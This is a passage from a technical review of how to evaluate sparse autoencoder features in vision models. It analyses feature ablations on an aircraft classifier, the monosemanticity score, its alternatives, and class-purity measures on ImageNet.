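Features 2545 and 6392 make the most useful comparison. The 737 is the most common family for both, and zeroing either one lowers the correct family's logit by almost the same amount. But when Sharma zeroed the window feature, the strongest rival's logit fell nearly as much as the correct family's. Those windows seem to be evidence for an airliner of some kind, as expected of a look-alike or shared-trait feature. When he zeroed the landing gear feature, the rival's logit rose, so this feature had been raising the 737's logit and lowering its closest competitor's.

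The same pattern holds across all eight features. The margin fell by 0.114 to 0.352 for the four features with the lowest entropy, and by 0.000 to 0.043 for the other four. If entropy were unrelated to the drop in margin, the four features with the lowest entropy would have the four largest drops with a probability of 1 in 70. So the class concentration of the top patches seems to be some evidence of discrimination, although it leaves many possibilities open.

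The choice of photographs may also explain part of this pattern. Sharma tested each feature only on the photographs behind its top 50 patches. For each of the three features with a fraction of 1.00, these photographs all show one family. For the flap fairing feature they show several, so the average could hide gains for some families and losses for others. The experiment also doesn't show how the 737 feature affects the model's output on a photograph of an A320. If the feature fires there, zeroing it should increase the A320's margin over the 737, which is well worth testing.

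A drop in margin also doesn't identify the visual property behind it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about changed predictions in general, and proposes strengthening or weakening a feature and turning the edited patch vectors back into a picture. The study tested explanations by asking a language model which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. For features of the vision model DINOv3 on photographs of cars, the language model was right 67.4% of the time after seeing only a feature's top examples (guessing would give 50%). Adding examples with low activation raised this to 73.2%, and also adding the edited pictures raised it to 74.3%. Most of the improvement came from the low-activation examples, which Sharma's 50 patches don't include. A similar test might show whether feature 2545 responds to the 737's landing gear or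 to its engines, which also appear among the top patches.

### Why no single feature changed a prediction

Sharma's explanation is that the classifier can identify an aircraft's family from its engines, windows, landing gear and overall shape together, and each feature carries only part of this evidence. Blurring a block of the picture disturbs many features at once, but zeroing one feature leaves the rest unchanged. Redundancy can also hide a feature's importance, as it can with network units.

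This is plausible, and a video study gives it some support. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise actions from SAE features, then zeroed the 50 features to which it gave the most weight. Accuracy fell only from 19.1% to 16.3%, compared with 19.2% after zeroing 50 random features. They also found that other ways of training the SAE concentrated the evidence in fewer features, so how widely it is spread depends partly on the SAE and not only on the task.

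The aircraft results alone don't show that the evidence is spread over many features, though. Blurring lowered the margin for the 737 feature's photographs by 5.7 on average but changed only two of 50 predictions. A drop of that size would take about 16 features as influential as the 747 feature, the strongest of the eight. With such large margins, zeroing one feature would almost certainly change no predictions, whether the remaining evidence was spread over 20 features or concentrated in two or three that Sharma didn't pick. Zeroing several features together, as later experiments do for other classes, would help distinguish these possibilities.

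Suppressing a single feature can sometimes change a prediction. Besides the blue jay, Stevens and colleagues show a Canada warbler, which has a necklace of black markings on its chest. When they suppressed a feature for such patterns, the classifier's prediction changed to Wilson's warbler, a similar species without the necklace. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In each case, the new prediction was a look-alike that lacked the trait, so these examples are about as close to evidence of fine-grained discrimination as a changed prediction can be. But they are hand-picked, so they don't show how often suppressing one feature has this effect. The bird classifier was also less accurate than the aircraft classifier (79.9% against 92.2%), so the margins to overcome may have been smaller.

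### Eight features from one SAE

Sharma chose the eight features, about 0.1% of the SAE's 8,192, from the 100 most strongly active because they were easy to interpret. Less active features may have smaller effects, and features that are hard to interpret may behave differently. Sharma acknowledges that the selection may not be representative, and that the study covers only one network, one layer and one dataset. The relation between entropy and margin is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test on all features that fire on enough photographs.

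The results could even change if Sharma retrained the same SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and paired each sampled feature with its closest match in another SAE. Li then removed each feature separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and SAE size, between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, compared with none when Li shuffled the matches. The SAEs were trained on DINOv2 and SigLIP, another model trained on images and text, so the range may not apply to ConvNeXt. But a second SAE trained on the aircraft classifier might well have no close equivalent of the 747 feature, or have one whose removal affects the margin differently.

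## Scoring CLIP features by how alike their images are

The bird and aircraft studies relied on class labels, but many features respond to things that no dataset has labels for. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed the monosemanticity score (MS), which needs no labels and was computed earlier for the invented features. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, and Pach, Karthik and colleagues argue that images that strongly activate the same feature probably show the same concept if they resemble each other. The score uses every image in a large set, so nobody has to decide how many top images to inspect. That choice is awkward because 16 images may be nearly all of those that activate a narrow feature but only a tiny fraction of those that activate a broad one.

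Image similarity reliably indicates a shared concept when the possible concepts look very different, such as koalas and hockey games, but it's less clear that it works for concepts that look alike, such as two species of gull.

### From activations to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. An image encoder, separate from the model whose features are being scored, turns each image into a vector. Pach and colleagues mainly use DINOv2.
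2. For every pair of images, take the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Rescale the feature's values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. Weight each pair by the product of its two rescaled values.
5. Add up the weighted similarities and divide by the total weight.

The last two steps give the weighted average introduced earlier. The rescaling is new, and it replaces the feature's value $a_i$ on each image with

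$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

Suppose a feature has values of 4 and 3 on two gull pictures, 1 on a crow and 0 on a bus. The rescaled values are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The pair of gulls has a weight of 0.75, the two gull-crow pairs have weights of 0.25 and 0.19, and every pair with the bus has a weight of zero. If the similarity is 0.8 between the gulls and 0.3 between each gull and the crow, the score is 0.62. An unweighted average over the same three pairs would be 0.47.

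The lowest value of an SAE feature is almost always zero, so the third step only divides its values by the maximum. This factor cancels out in the final division, so rescaling doesn't affect the scores of SAE features. It does affect the scores of the original network's units, whose values can be negative.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues had already used a similar idea in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). Their interpretability index is based on the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most. They measured similarity in three ways: by average colour, by a perceptual measure that compares two images' activations inside a pretrained network, and by class labels, where a pair scores 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't.

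They tested the perceptual measure on data from an earlier experiment. People in that experiment saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The measure predicted their choices with an AUC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of a 50-layer network. It did less well in later layers, where one would expect features for species.

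The version based on labels helps explain what limits MS. For the invented gull features, it would give 0.74 for the class-selective feature and 0.25 for the look-alike feature, whereas the assumed image similarities gave 0.77 and 0.72. So averaging over pairs can separate the two kinds of feature if the similarity measure separates the species.

### Two versions of the formula

An early 2025 preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* prints a different formula. It divides the weighted sum by the number of pairs instead of by the total weight:

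$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \tilde a_i \tilde a_j s_{ij}$$

The preprint's formula would heavily penalise features that rarely fire, and a feature could get a high score only by firing strongly on almost every image. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, and a feature fires at full strength on 50 images of koalas and on nothing else. If the average similarity between those 50 images is 0.9, the published formula gives a score of 0.9. The preprint's formula gives about 0.0000009, because nearly all of the 1.25 billion pairs add nothing to the sum but still count in the denominator.

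The difference seems to be a misprint rather than a change of method. The preprint reports scores of 1.00 for some SAE features, but its formula could produce these only if all the images fully activated the feature and had the same direction in the encoder's space. The later formula is therefore the better one to implement, because the preprint's would mostly measure how often a feature fires.

### The highest scores and the average ones

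Pach and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on several layers of CLIP and compared each SAE's highest-scoring feature with the highest-scoring unit in the same layer. The table shows their results for the final layer and the averages from the preprint's appendix. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from smaller, nested subsets of their features.

| | Number of units or features | Highest MS | Average MS |
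|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same width | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| SAE, 16 times as wide | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The paper emphasises the highest scores, but each describes a single feature. A wider SAE has more chances to produce an extreme value, and the widest of the four SAEs has the highest maximum but the lowest average. Even a score of 1.00 can come from just two near-duplicate photographs, because if a feature fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between them.

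The average score also depends heavily on how many features may fire per image. When Pach and colleagues allowed one feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31.3% of the variance in the activations. With 50 features per image, the average fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 74.9%.

The comparison with the original units is less informative than it looks. These units all score about 0.01, with little variation. Rescaling sets a unit's lowest value to 0 and puts an ordinary image somewhere in the middle, so almost every pair of images has a substantial weight. Suppose 50 koala pictures have a rescaled value of 1 and the other 49,950 images have 0.5. Pairs of koalas then account for about four millionths of the total weight, so the unit's score would be about the average similarity of two random photographs, even though its gallery would contain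 only koalas.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to models of geographic location, calls this average the "uniform level". The original dimensions of those models scored at that level, as did directions found by two standard statistical methods. The study attributes a large part of the trained SAEs' score to the sparse code itself. Part of the difference between 0.01 and 0.82 in CLIP therefore comes from SAE features being zero on most images. A fairer comparison would zero all but the highest values of each original unit before scoring it.

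### What the user study tested

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each question, workers saw two grids, each with the 16 ImageNet training images that most activated a unit or feature, and answered, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three workers answered each question, and the researchers checked whether the majority chose the grid with the higher MS.

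The table groups the questions by the difference between the two DINOv2-based scores. The last column shows how often people agreed with CLIP-based scores on the same questions.

| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Questions | Agreement with DINOv2 scores | Agreement with CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
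| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The published paper reports 82.8% agreement overall, rising from 56.6% for the smallest differences to 100% for the largest. The overall figure treats all differences between 0 and 0.9 as equally common. Weighting the rows of the table above by their number of questions gives about 81%. The preprint's main text gives 79.0% overall, 55.7% for the smallest differences and 93.5% for the largest, but its appendix, where the table comes from, matches the published range of 56.6% to 100%.

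Guessing would produce 50% agreement, and with 126 questions, chance could easily account for the extra six or seven percentage points in the first row. So the study supports using MS to decide which of two features is more coherent when their scores are far apart, but gives almost no support for doing so when the scores differ by less than 0.1.

### Why similar species give similar scores

A class-selective feature and a look-alike feature will often differ by less than 0.1. Let $w$ be the average similarity between two images of the same species and $b$ the average between images of two different species in the group. A feature that fires equally on all images of one species, and on nothing else, scores $w$. If a look-alike feature fires equally on $g$ species, about $1/g$ of its pairs show the same species, so its score is roughly

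$$\frac{w}{g} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right) b$$

The difference between the two scores is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)(w - b)$$

The difference between the two scores is always smaller than $w - b$. If two pictures of the same gull species are on average only 0.1 more similar than two pictures of different gull species, the scores differ by less than 0.1, however many species the look-alike feature covers. If it covers two species, the scores differ by more than 0.1 only when $w - b$ exceeds 0.2.

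The size of $w - b$ for real species depends on the encoder, and DINOv2 may separate some species clearly. You can measure $w - b$ before scoring any features, using a few labelled photographs of each species. If it is only 0.03, MS is of little use for finding features that distinguish those species.

More questions of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers drew the features at random, so few questions can have compared two gull features. In such a comparison, the workers would probably have seen two grids of grey and white birds and picked the one with more uniform poses or backgrounds. High agreement with people would show that MS measures visual similarity, but it wouldn't show that MS measures how well a feature distinguishes species.

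Pach and colleagues inserted their SAE into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and raised single features to see how the answers changed. Raising a golden retriever feature could produce output about dogs of any kind. They suggest that the SAE may separate breeds that the language model can't distinguish well. But the feature could also be a look-alike feature for dogs, with strongest images that happen to show golden retrievers. A high MS would fit both explanations. The within-group AUC for golden retrievers against similar breeds would help decide between them, because it doesn't involve the language model.

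### An encoder that can't separate two species

The limiting case is an encoder that represents two species in exactly the same way. The average similarity between two images is then the same number, $m$, whether they show species A twice, species B twice or one of each. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be a feature's total activation on the two species. With many images, and with activation strength unrelated to anything else that the encoder represents, the score is

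$$\text{MS} \approx \frac{W_A^2\, m + 2 W_A W_B\, m + W_B^2\, m}{(W_A + W_B)^2} = m$$

A feature that fires only on species A and one that fires equally on both species both have an MS of $m$, because the activations cancel out. Yet their within-group AUCs could be 1.0 and 0.5. Adding more images makes the estimate of $m$ more precise but doesn't help separate the features.

The encoder may still represent other differences between the pictures, and these can shift the scores in the wrong direction, as with the earlier feature for gulls in flight. Suppose the outside encoder produces the vectors $g \pm p \pm s$ from the first reconstruction example, where the shared gull component $g$, the pose $p$ and the species $s$ have squared lengths 100, 4 and 1. Each vector has squared length 105, and two pictures of the same species in different poses have a similarity of $(100 - 4 + 1)/105$, or 0.924.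 The table gives the scores of three features, first with this encoder and then with one that lacks the species component.

| The feature fires on | MS, encoder with species component | MS, encoder without it |
|---|---|---|
| One species, both poses | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Both species, both poses | 0.952 | 0.962 |
| Both species, one pose | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Even when the encoder represents the species, the class-selective feature scores only 0.01 higher than the broad gull feature. The feature for a single pose has the highest MS with both encoders, so someone who kept the top-ranked feature would keep that one, although it carries no information about the species.

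This could have a larger effect if the score became a training target. *MonoLoss* (2026) proposes a training objective for monosemantic features that uses MS. Rewarding an SAE for high scores doesn't train it to separate species that the encoder doesn't separate, and might train it to split gulls by pose.

### Encoders whose vectors all point in similar directions

Some encoders give high similarities to almost any pair of images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. An encoder whose vectors cluster around one direction in this way is called anisotropic.

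When each of the three models served as the outside encoder for MS, CLIP consistently gave the highest scores, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3. The average similarities followed the same order, so a high score could come from the encoder rather than the features.

A simple model shows how large the effect should be. Suppose that all the vectors contain the same extra component, at right angles to everything else, which accounts for a share $m$ of each vector's squared length. A similarity of $s$ then becomes $m + (1 - m)s$, and because MS is an average of similarities, it changes in the same way:

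$$\text{MS}_{\text{new}} = m + (1 - m)\,\text{MS}$$

This raises every score but also shrinks the differences between them. If $m$ is 0.52, as for CLIP, a difference of 0.10 becomes 0.048.

Pach and colleagues' results roughly fit this model. The original units in CLIP's final layer average 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. The features of the SAE four times as wide average 0.23 with DINOv2, so the formula predicts about 0.60 with CLIP, and the reported average is 0.62. In the user study, differences between features ranged up to 0.9 with DINOv2 but only up to 0.5 with CLIP.

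However, people agreed with the CLIP scores about as often as with the DINOv2 scores. Inflation alone doesn't change the order of the features, because a feature that scores higher before inflation also scores higher after it. So anisotropy is a serious problem when comparing scores from different encoders, but less of one when ranking features under a single encoder. Subtracting the average similarity $m$ from a score and dividing by $1 - m$ would remove most of the inflation, at least if the simple model holds, but it wouldn't restore a species difference that the encoder never represented.

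In most of their comparisons between models, Filus and Pokuciński use each model as the encoder for its own SAE. CLIP's features are then likely to score higher than DINOv3's even if they are no more coherent. Pach and colleagues avoided this in their main results by using DINOv2 as the encoder for every model. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which also applies MS to vision SAEs, points out that their encoder differs from the model being explained. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers name the encoder.

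### A score based on the SAE's own features

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need an outside encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). It describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, where a feature counts as active if its value exceeds its average during training. If $B_i$ and $B_j$ are the sets for two images, their similarity is the number of features they share divided by the number in either set:

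$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

A feature's TMS is the average of this fraction over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate the feature. The reasoning is that a feature for wings will often fire together with features for beaks and feathers, whereas a feature for several unrelated things will fire with a more varied set of features.

For two gull species, the result depends on the other features in the SAE. Suppose each gull picture activates ten features: six that fire on all gulls, one for its species, and three that differ from picture to picture. Two pictures of the same species share seven features out of 13, a similarity of 0.54. Two pictures of different species share six out of 14, or 0.43. A class-selective feature would score 0.54, and a look-alike feature that fires on four species would score about 0.46. The difference is again less than 0.1 and comes entirely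 from the species features, so the score would be least useful in an SAE with few of them.

TMS also has a bias that may give higher scores to SAEs with few active features per image, even if their features are no more coherent. Two images on which a feature is active always share at least that feature. If exactly $K$ features are active on each image, the lowest possible similarity is therefore $1/(2K-1)$, which is 0.053 for $K = 10$ but only 0.008 for $K = 64$. This difference matters because the scores are small. In one of the paper's SAEs, with $K = 32$, the average TMS was 0.084.

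The two measures largely agree when the encoder is not very anisotropic. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs for each of the three models, varying type, width and $K$. For DINOv3, the rank correlation between TMS and MS across features was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. For CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

### Does a higher score predict a larger effect?

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict how much a classifier relies on a few features. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the 100 classes from the SAE's features. For each class, they set the $N$ features with the largest weights to zero and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. They then correlated this drop with the SAE's average TMS and average MS.

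| Model | Features removed | Correlation with TMS | Correlation with MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 | 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 32 | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| BLIP2 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

TMS predicts the drop better for CLIP, the most anisotropic model, and MS predicts it slightly better for DINOv3. For BLIP2, MS is better when up to eight features are removed, and TMS is better when 16 or 32 are removed. Each correlation is computed from only 18 SAEs, so small differences such as 0.78 versus 0.72 could easily be due to chance.

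The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show that a high-scoring feature matters more than a low-scoring one in the same SAE. They may also partly reflect the choice of $K$, the number of features active per image. Removing one feature takes away a larger share of the evidence when $K$ is 10 than when it is 64, and SAEs with small $K$ also tend to get higher scores. Comparing SAEs with the same $K$ would show whether the scores are informative beyond the effect of $K$.

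The test also differs from Sharma's experiment, in which the edited activations passed through the rest of the aircraft classifier. Here, a new classifier takes the SAE's features directly as input, so the drop doesn't show what CLIP or DINOv3 itself relies on.

As with the network units, a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the removed features were class-selective. Accuracy on similar classes, which the test doesn't report, would help settle whether they were. Removing a general dog feature should lower accuracy on both golden retrievers and other breeds. Removing a golden retriever feature should leave accuracy on other breeds about the same or even raise it, because the classifier would mistake fewer of those dogs for golden retrievers.

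## Image similarity and class purity measured on the same ImageNet features

Class purity separated the invented class-selective feature from the invented look-alike one, but the monosemanticity score (MS) hardly did. Reporting both could be more informative than reporting either alone, so a comparison of the two on real features would be useful.

Jacquier and colleagues computed image similarity and class purity for the same SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on representations of ImageNet images from three models: CLIP and SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, and a vision transformer (ViT) that learned from class labels. Each SAE kept $k$ features per image, with $k$ set to 32, 64 or 128.

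Their aim was to test two penalties, which act on a feature's values before TopK makes its selection:

- The off-support penalty adds up the values that TopK is about to discard and pushes them towards zero. A feature that responds weakly to an image is then less likely to make the cut on similar images.
- The ratio penalty divides the sum of all the values (the L1 norm) by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). The square of this ratio is roughly the number of features doing the work. It is 4 for the values 1, 1, 1, 1 but only 1.6 for 3, 1, 0, 0, so the penalty favours a few large values over many small ones.

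Both penalties apply only to features that TopK selected for at least one image in the current training batch. Without this restriction, many features stopped firing altogether.

### The model with the lowest similarity has the highest weighted purity

These are averages over features for the ordinary SAEs, which have neither penalty, at $k = 32$. Binary purity is the class purity defined earlier, and weighted purity weights each image by the feature's value on it.

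| Model | MS | Binary purity | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.290 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0.417 |

The ViT has by far the lowest MS and the highest weighted purity. Its features might therefore respond to classes whose members don't look much alike, while SigLIP2's respond to similar images from several classes. If so, the ViT's features are closer to class-selective features and SigLIP2's are closer to look-alike features.

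The MS values can't support this conclusion, because Jacquier and colleagues measured similarity with the same model that supplied each SAE's input. Each model's scores therefore depend on how similar its vectors are to one another in general, as in the comparisons by Filus and Pokuciński, and this could easily reverse the ranking.

Suppose the average similarity of two random images were 0.45 for SigLIP2, 0.30 for CLIP and 0.05 for the ViT. These numbers are invented, but each is below the lowest average MS reported for its model. The earlier correction for inflated scores would then give 0.25 for SigLIP2, 0.28 for CLIP and 0.31 for the ViT. The ViT would rank first on both MS and weighted purity.

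The difference between the two kinds of purity is easier to interpret, because it doesn't involve an encoder. If a feature has binary purity $p$ and weighted purity $w$, its average value on the commonest class, divided by its average value on the other images that activate it, is

$$r = \frac{w\,(1 - p)}{p\,(1 - w)}$$

Putting the table's averages into this formula gives a ratio of about 1.4 for CLIP and SigLIP2 and 2.2 for the ViT. At $k = 128$, the ratio is 1.7 for CLIP and SigLIP2 and 4.2 for the ViT. These figures are rough because they treat the averages as if they described a single typical feature. They suggest that the ViT's features fire on many classes but much more strongly on one of them, which is plausible for a model trained on class labels.

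Such a feature could still be a look-alike feature. Its weaker firings may be on the most similar classes or on unrelated ones. A within-group AUC would distinguish these cases, but neither kind of purity does.

### A ceiling on purity

Jacquier and colleagues computed purity on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images, 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. If TopK keeps $k = 32$ features per image, the 8,192 features fire 1.6 million times in total, or about 195 times each on average. A feature that fires on 195 images can't have more than 50 of them from one class, so its purity is at most 50/195, or 0.26. At $k = 64$ the average feature fires on 391 images and its purity is at most 0.13, and at $k = 128$ it fires on 781 and its purity is at most 0.06.

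In general, with $N$ images, $C$ equally large classes and $m$ features, the ceiling for a feature that fires at the average rate is

$$\frac{N / C}{N k / m} = \frac{m}{C k}$$

The number of images cancels out, so a larger test set wouldn't raise the ceiling. With 8,192 features and 1,000 classes, there are about eight features per class, but each image activates 32, so most of those 32 must also fire on other classes.

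| | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the average firing rate | 0.256 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| CLIP, binary purity | 0.220 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| SigLIP2, binary purity | 0.285 | 0.240 | 0.188 |
| Supervised ViT, binary purity | 0.244 | 0.127 | 0.065 |

The ViT's purity is close to the ceiling at all three settings, but that ceiling holds only when all features fire equally often. In that case, purity this high would require nearly every feature to fire on all 50 images of some class. Features rarely fire equally often, and when they don't, their average purity can exceed the ceiling.

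Average purity can be close to 1 even when unselective features account for most firings. In an extreme example, 24 features fire on every image, and another 8,000 each fire only on the 50 images of one class, with eight features per class. Every image then activates 32 features, as required. The 8,000 features have a purity of 1 and the other 24 have a purity of 0.001, so the average is 0.997. The 24 unselective features account for three quarters of all firings but only 0.3% of the features in the average.

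The limit of 0.256 would hold however unevenly the features fired if the average weighted each feature by how often it fires, but the published averages weight all features that fire at all equally. SigLIP2's average of 0.188 at $k = 128$ is almost three times the limit for that $k$, so its features must fire unevenly. At least one must have a purity of 0.188 or more and therefore fire on at most 266 images, about a third of the average. SigLIP2's SAEs also had the most features that never fired (120 at this setting, against 2 for CLIP and none for the ViT), which also suggests uneven firing.

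A fall in purity as $k$ rises isn't good evidence that the features have become less selective. The ViT's average purity drops from 0.244 to 0.065, but the ceiling on purity also drops by a factor of four. The ceiling doesn't apply to weighted purity in the same way, because a feature can fire on 781 images and still have most of its total activation on 50 of them. This is how the ViT's weighted purity can be 0.224 at $k = 128$.

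### Rare features and the choice of the commonest class

Rare features, by contrast, can have high purity without being class-selective. A feature that fires on $n$ images has a purity of at least $1/n$, because its most common class contains at least one of them. A feature that fires on eight random ImageNet images will usually have a purity of 0.125, about twice the highest value possible for a feature that fires on 781. Noisy features that rarely fire can therefore raise an SAE's average purity.

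Part of the problem is that the same images determine both the most common class and the purity. One could instead choose the class on the training images and measure purity on the validation images, where eight random pictures would almost never include the chosen class. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, ran a similar check on SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of ImageNet. They linked features to classes on the training images and tested whether the links held on the validation images. For a TopK SAE, only 17.7% of the links held, compared with 68.3% for an SAE trained with an L1 penalty. More than half of the TopK SAE's features didn't fire on any validation image, which may explain part of the low figure.

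To find the links, Stępień and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a feature fires on a class with how often it fires overall:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{class})}{P(\text{fires})}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the share of the feature's firings that belong to the class, divided by the class's share of all images. Every class makes up 0.001 of ImageNet's validation set, so for a feature's most common class the fraction is 1,000 times the feature's purity. Any upper limit on a feature's purity therefore also limits its PMI. Under simplifying assumptions, Stępień and colleagues show that the ideal rule links a feature to a class when their PMI passes a threshold, which is lower for features that fire more often. A feature that fires on 781 images would then need a lower purity to be linked to a class than one that fires on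 50.

Firing frequency still matters when purity is divided by each feature's own ceiling. For a feature that fires on 50 or more images, the result is recall, the share of images in its most common class that activate it. A feature that fires on every image in the dataset would therefore get a perfect score.

It's better to report purity alongside the number of images a feature fires on. Suppose two features have a purity of 0.25, but one fires on 200 images and the other on eight. The first fires on all 50 images of its most common class and 150 others, while the second fires on only two images from its most common class. MS might then help with the first feature, because the 150 other images should have a higher MS if they come from three similar classes than if they come from unrelated ones, provided that the encoder represents the resemblance.

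*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* plots CLIP features in a similar way, by how often and how strongly they fire, with colour showing class entropy. Many features that fired rarely and weakly and had high entropy were impossible to interpret. The study suggests that a feature that fires often represents either a common concept or noise. Both would count as impure in an average purity score.

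### What the penalties changed

At $k = 32$, the off-support penalty raised all three averages for every model, most of all for the ViT.

| Model and SAE | MS | Binary purity | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, off-support penalty | 0.526 | 0.278 | 0.357 |
| CLIP, ratio penalty | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.306 |
| SigLIP2, off-support penalty | 0.594 | 0.310 | 0.382 |
| SigLIP2, ratio penalty | 0.586 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
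| ViT, off-support penalty | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.553 |
| ViT, ratio penalty | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.479 |

The same was generally true at the other settings. The only exceptions were with the ratio penalty on SigLIP2, where mean MS fell very slightly at two settings and binary purity did at one. The reconstructions were about as accurate as before.

The improvement in purity is more convincing than the improvement in MS, because Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty that gave the highest MS on the validation images. They didn't use labels for this choice, so the procedure didn't directly favour high purity.

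Even so, firing frequency may explain part of the gain. With the off-support penalty, the ViT's average binary purity is 0.384, well above the ceiling of 0.256. Either the penalty made the features fire less evenly, or it left some images with fewer than 32 positive values for TopK to keep. Features that fire on fewer images will often score higher on MS too, because a smaller set of images tends to be more uniform. Comparing features with and without the penalty, matched for the number of images they fire on, could show whether it also makes them better at separating classes.

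Jacquier and colleagues also inspected images from the top, middle and bottom of a feature's activation range, whereas ordinary galleries show only the top. In the ViT's SAE with the off-support penalty, even the ten images that activated each examined feature most weakly showed the same concept as the rest. Without the penalty, the images became more mixed as activation weakened. To avoid picking favourable cases, they fixed most of the features' positions in the MS ranking beforehand. But all of these positions were among the top 350 of 8,192, so the comparison doesn't describe a typical feature.

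### Purer features didn't make classification easier

If purer features carried more information about the class, fewer of them should be enough to recognise an image. Jacquier and colleagues tested this by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the SAE's features. They kept only the few largest feature values for each image and set the rest to zero. They repeated this keeping different numbers of features, and summarised the results for up to 32 features in a score that is roughly the average accuracy.

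At $k = 64$, the ratio penalty raised this score from 0.601 to 0.725 for CLIP and from 0.751 to 0.782 for the ViT. The gain came from the smallest feature budgets. With 32 features retained, accuracy rose only from 80.9% to 81.5% for CLIP and stayed at 80.1% for the ViT.

The off-support penalty made almost no difference to the CLIP probes, even though it raised purity from 0.150 to 0.207, while the ratio penalty raised it only to 0.164. So an SAE can have purer features without its few strongest features containing more information about the class.

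One reason is that a probe combines features that may each cover several classes, as the steering directions for bird species do, while purity is measured for one feature at a time.

### Purity when images have several labels

Each ImageNet picture has one label, but most photographs show several things. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) measured purity on Open Images, where a picture can have many labels. They trained a single SAE on DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder together, so that each feature would stand for the same thing in all three. For each feature, they took the $N$ images with the highest values and calculated the share that had the most common label among them. They did the same for USAE, an earlier method for sharing features between models.

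| Images counted | SPARC, DINO | SPARC, CLIP images | USAE, CLIP images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.601 |
| Top 25 | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.553 |
| Top 50 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.524 |
| Top 100 | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.495 |
| All that fire | 0.528 | 0.530 | 0.420 |

Class purity is about a third lower across all the images that activate a feature than across its top ten, so showing only the top ten would make these features look much purer than they are.

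Purity values for pictures with several labels aren't comparable with those for ImageNet. Such a picture has more chances to share a label with the others, and a common label gives almost any feature a high score. If 30% of all pictures had the label "tree", a feature that fired at random would have a purity of about 0.30. ImageNet's limit of 50 images per class doesn't apply either.

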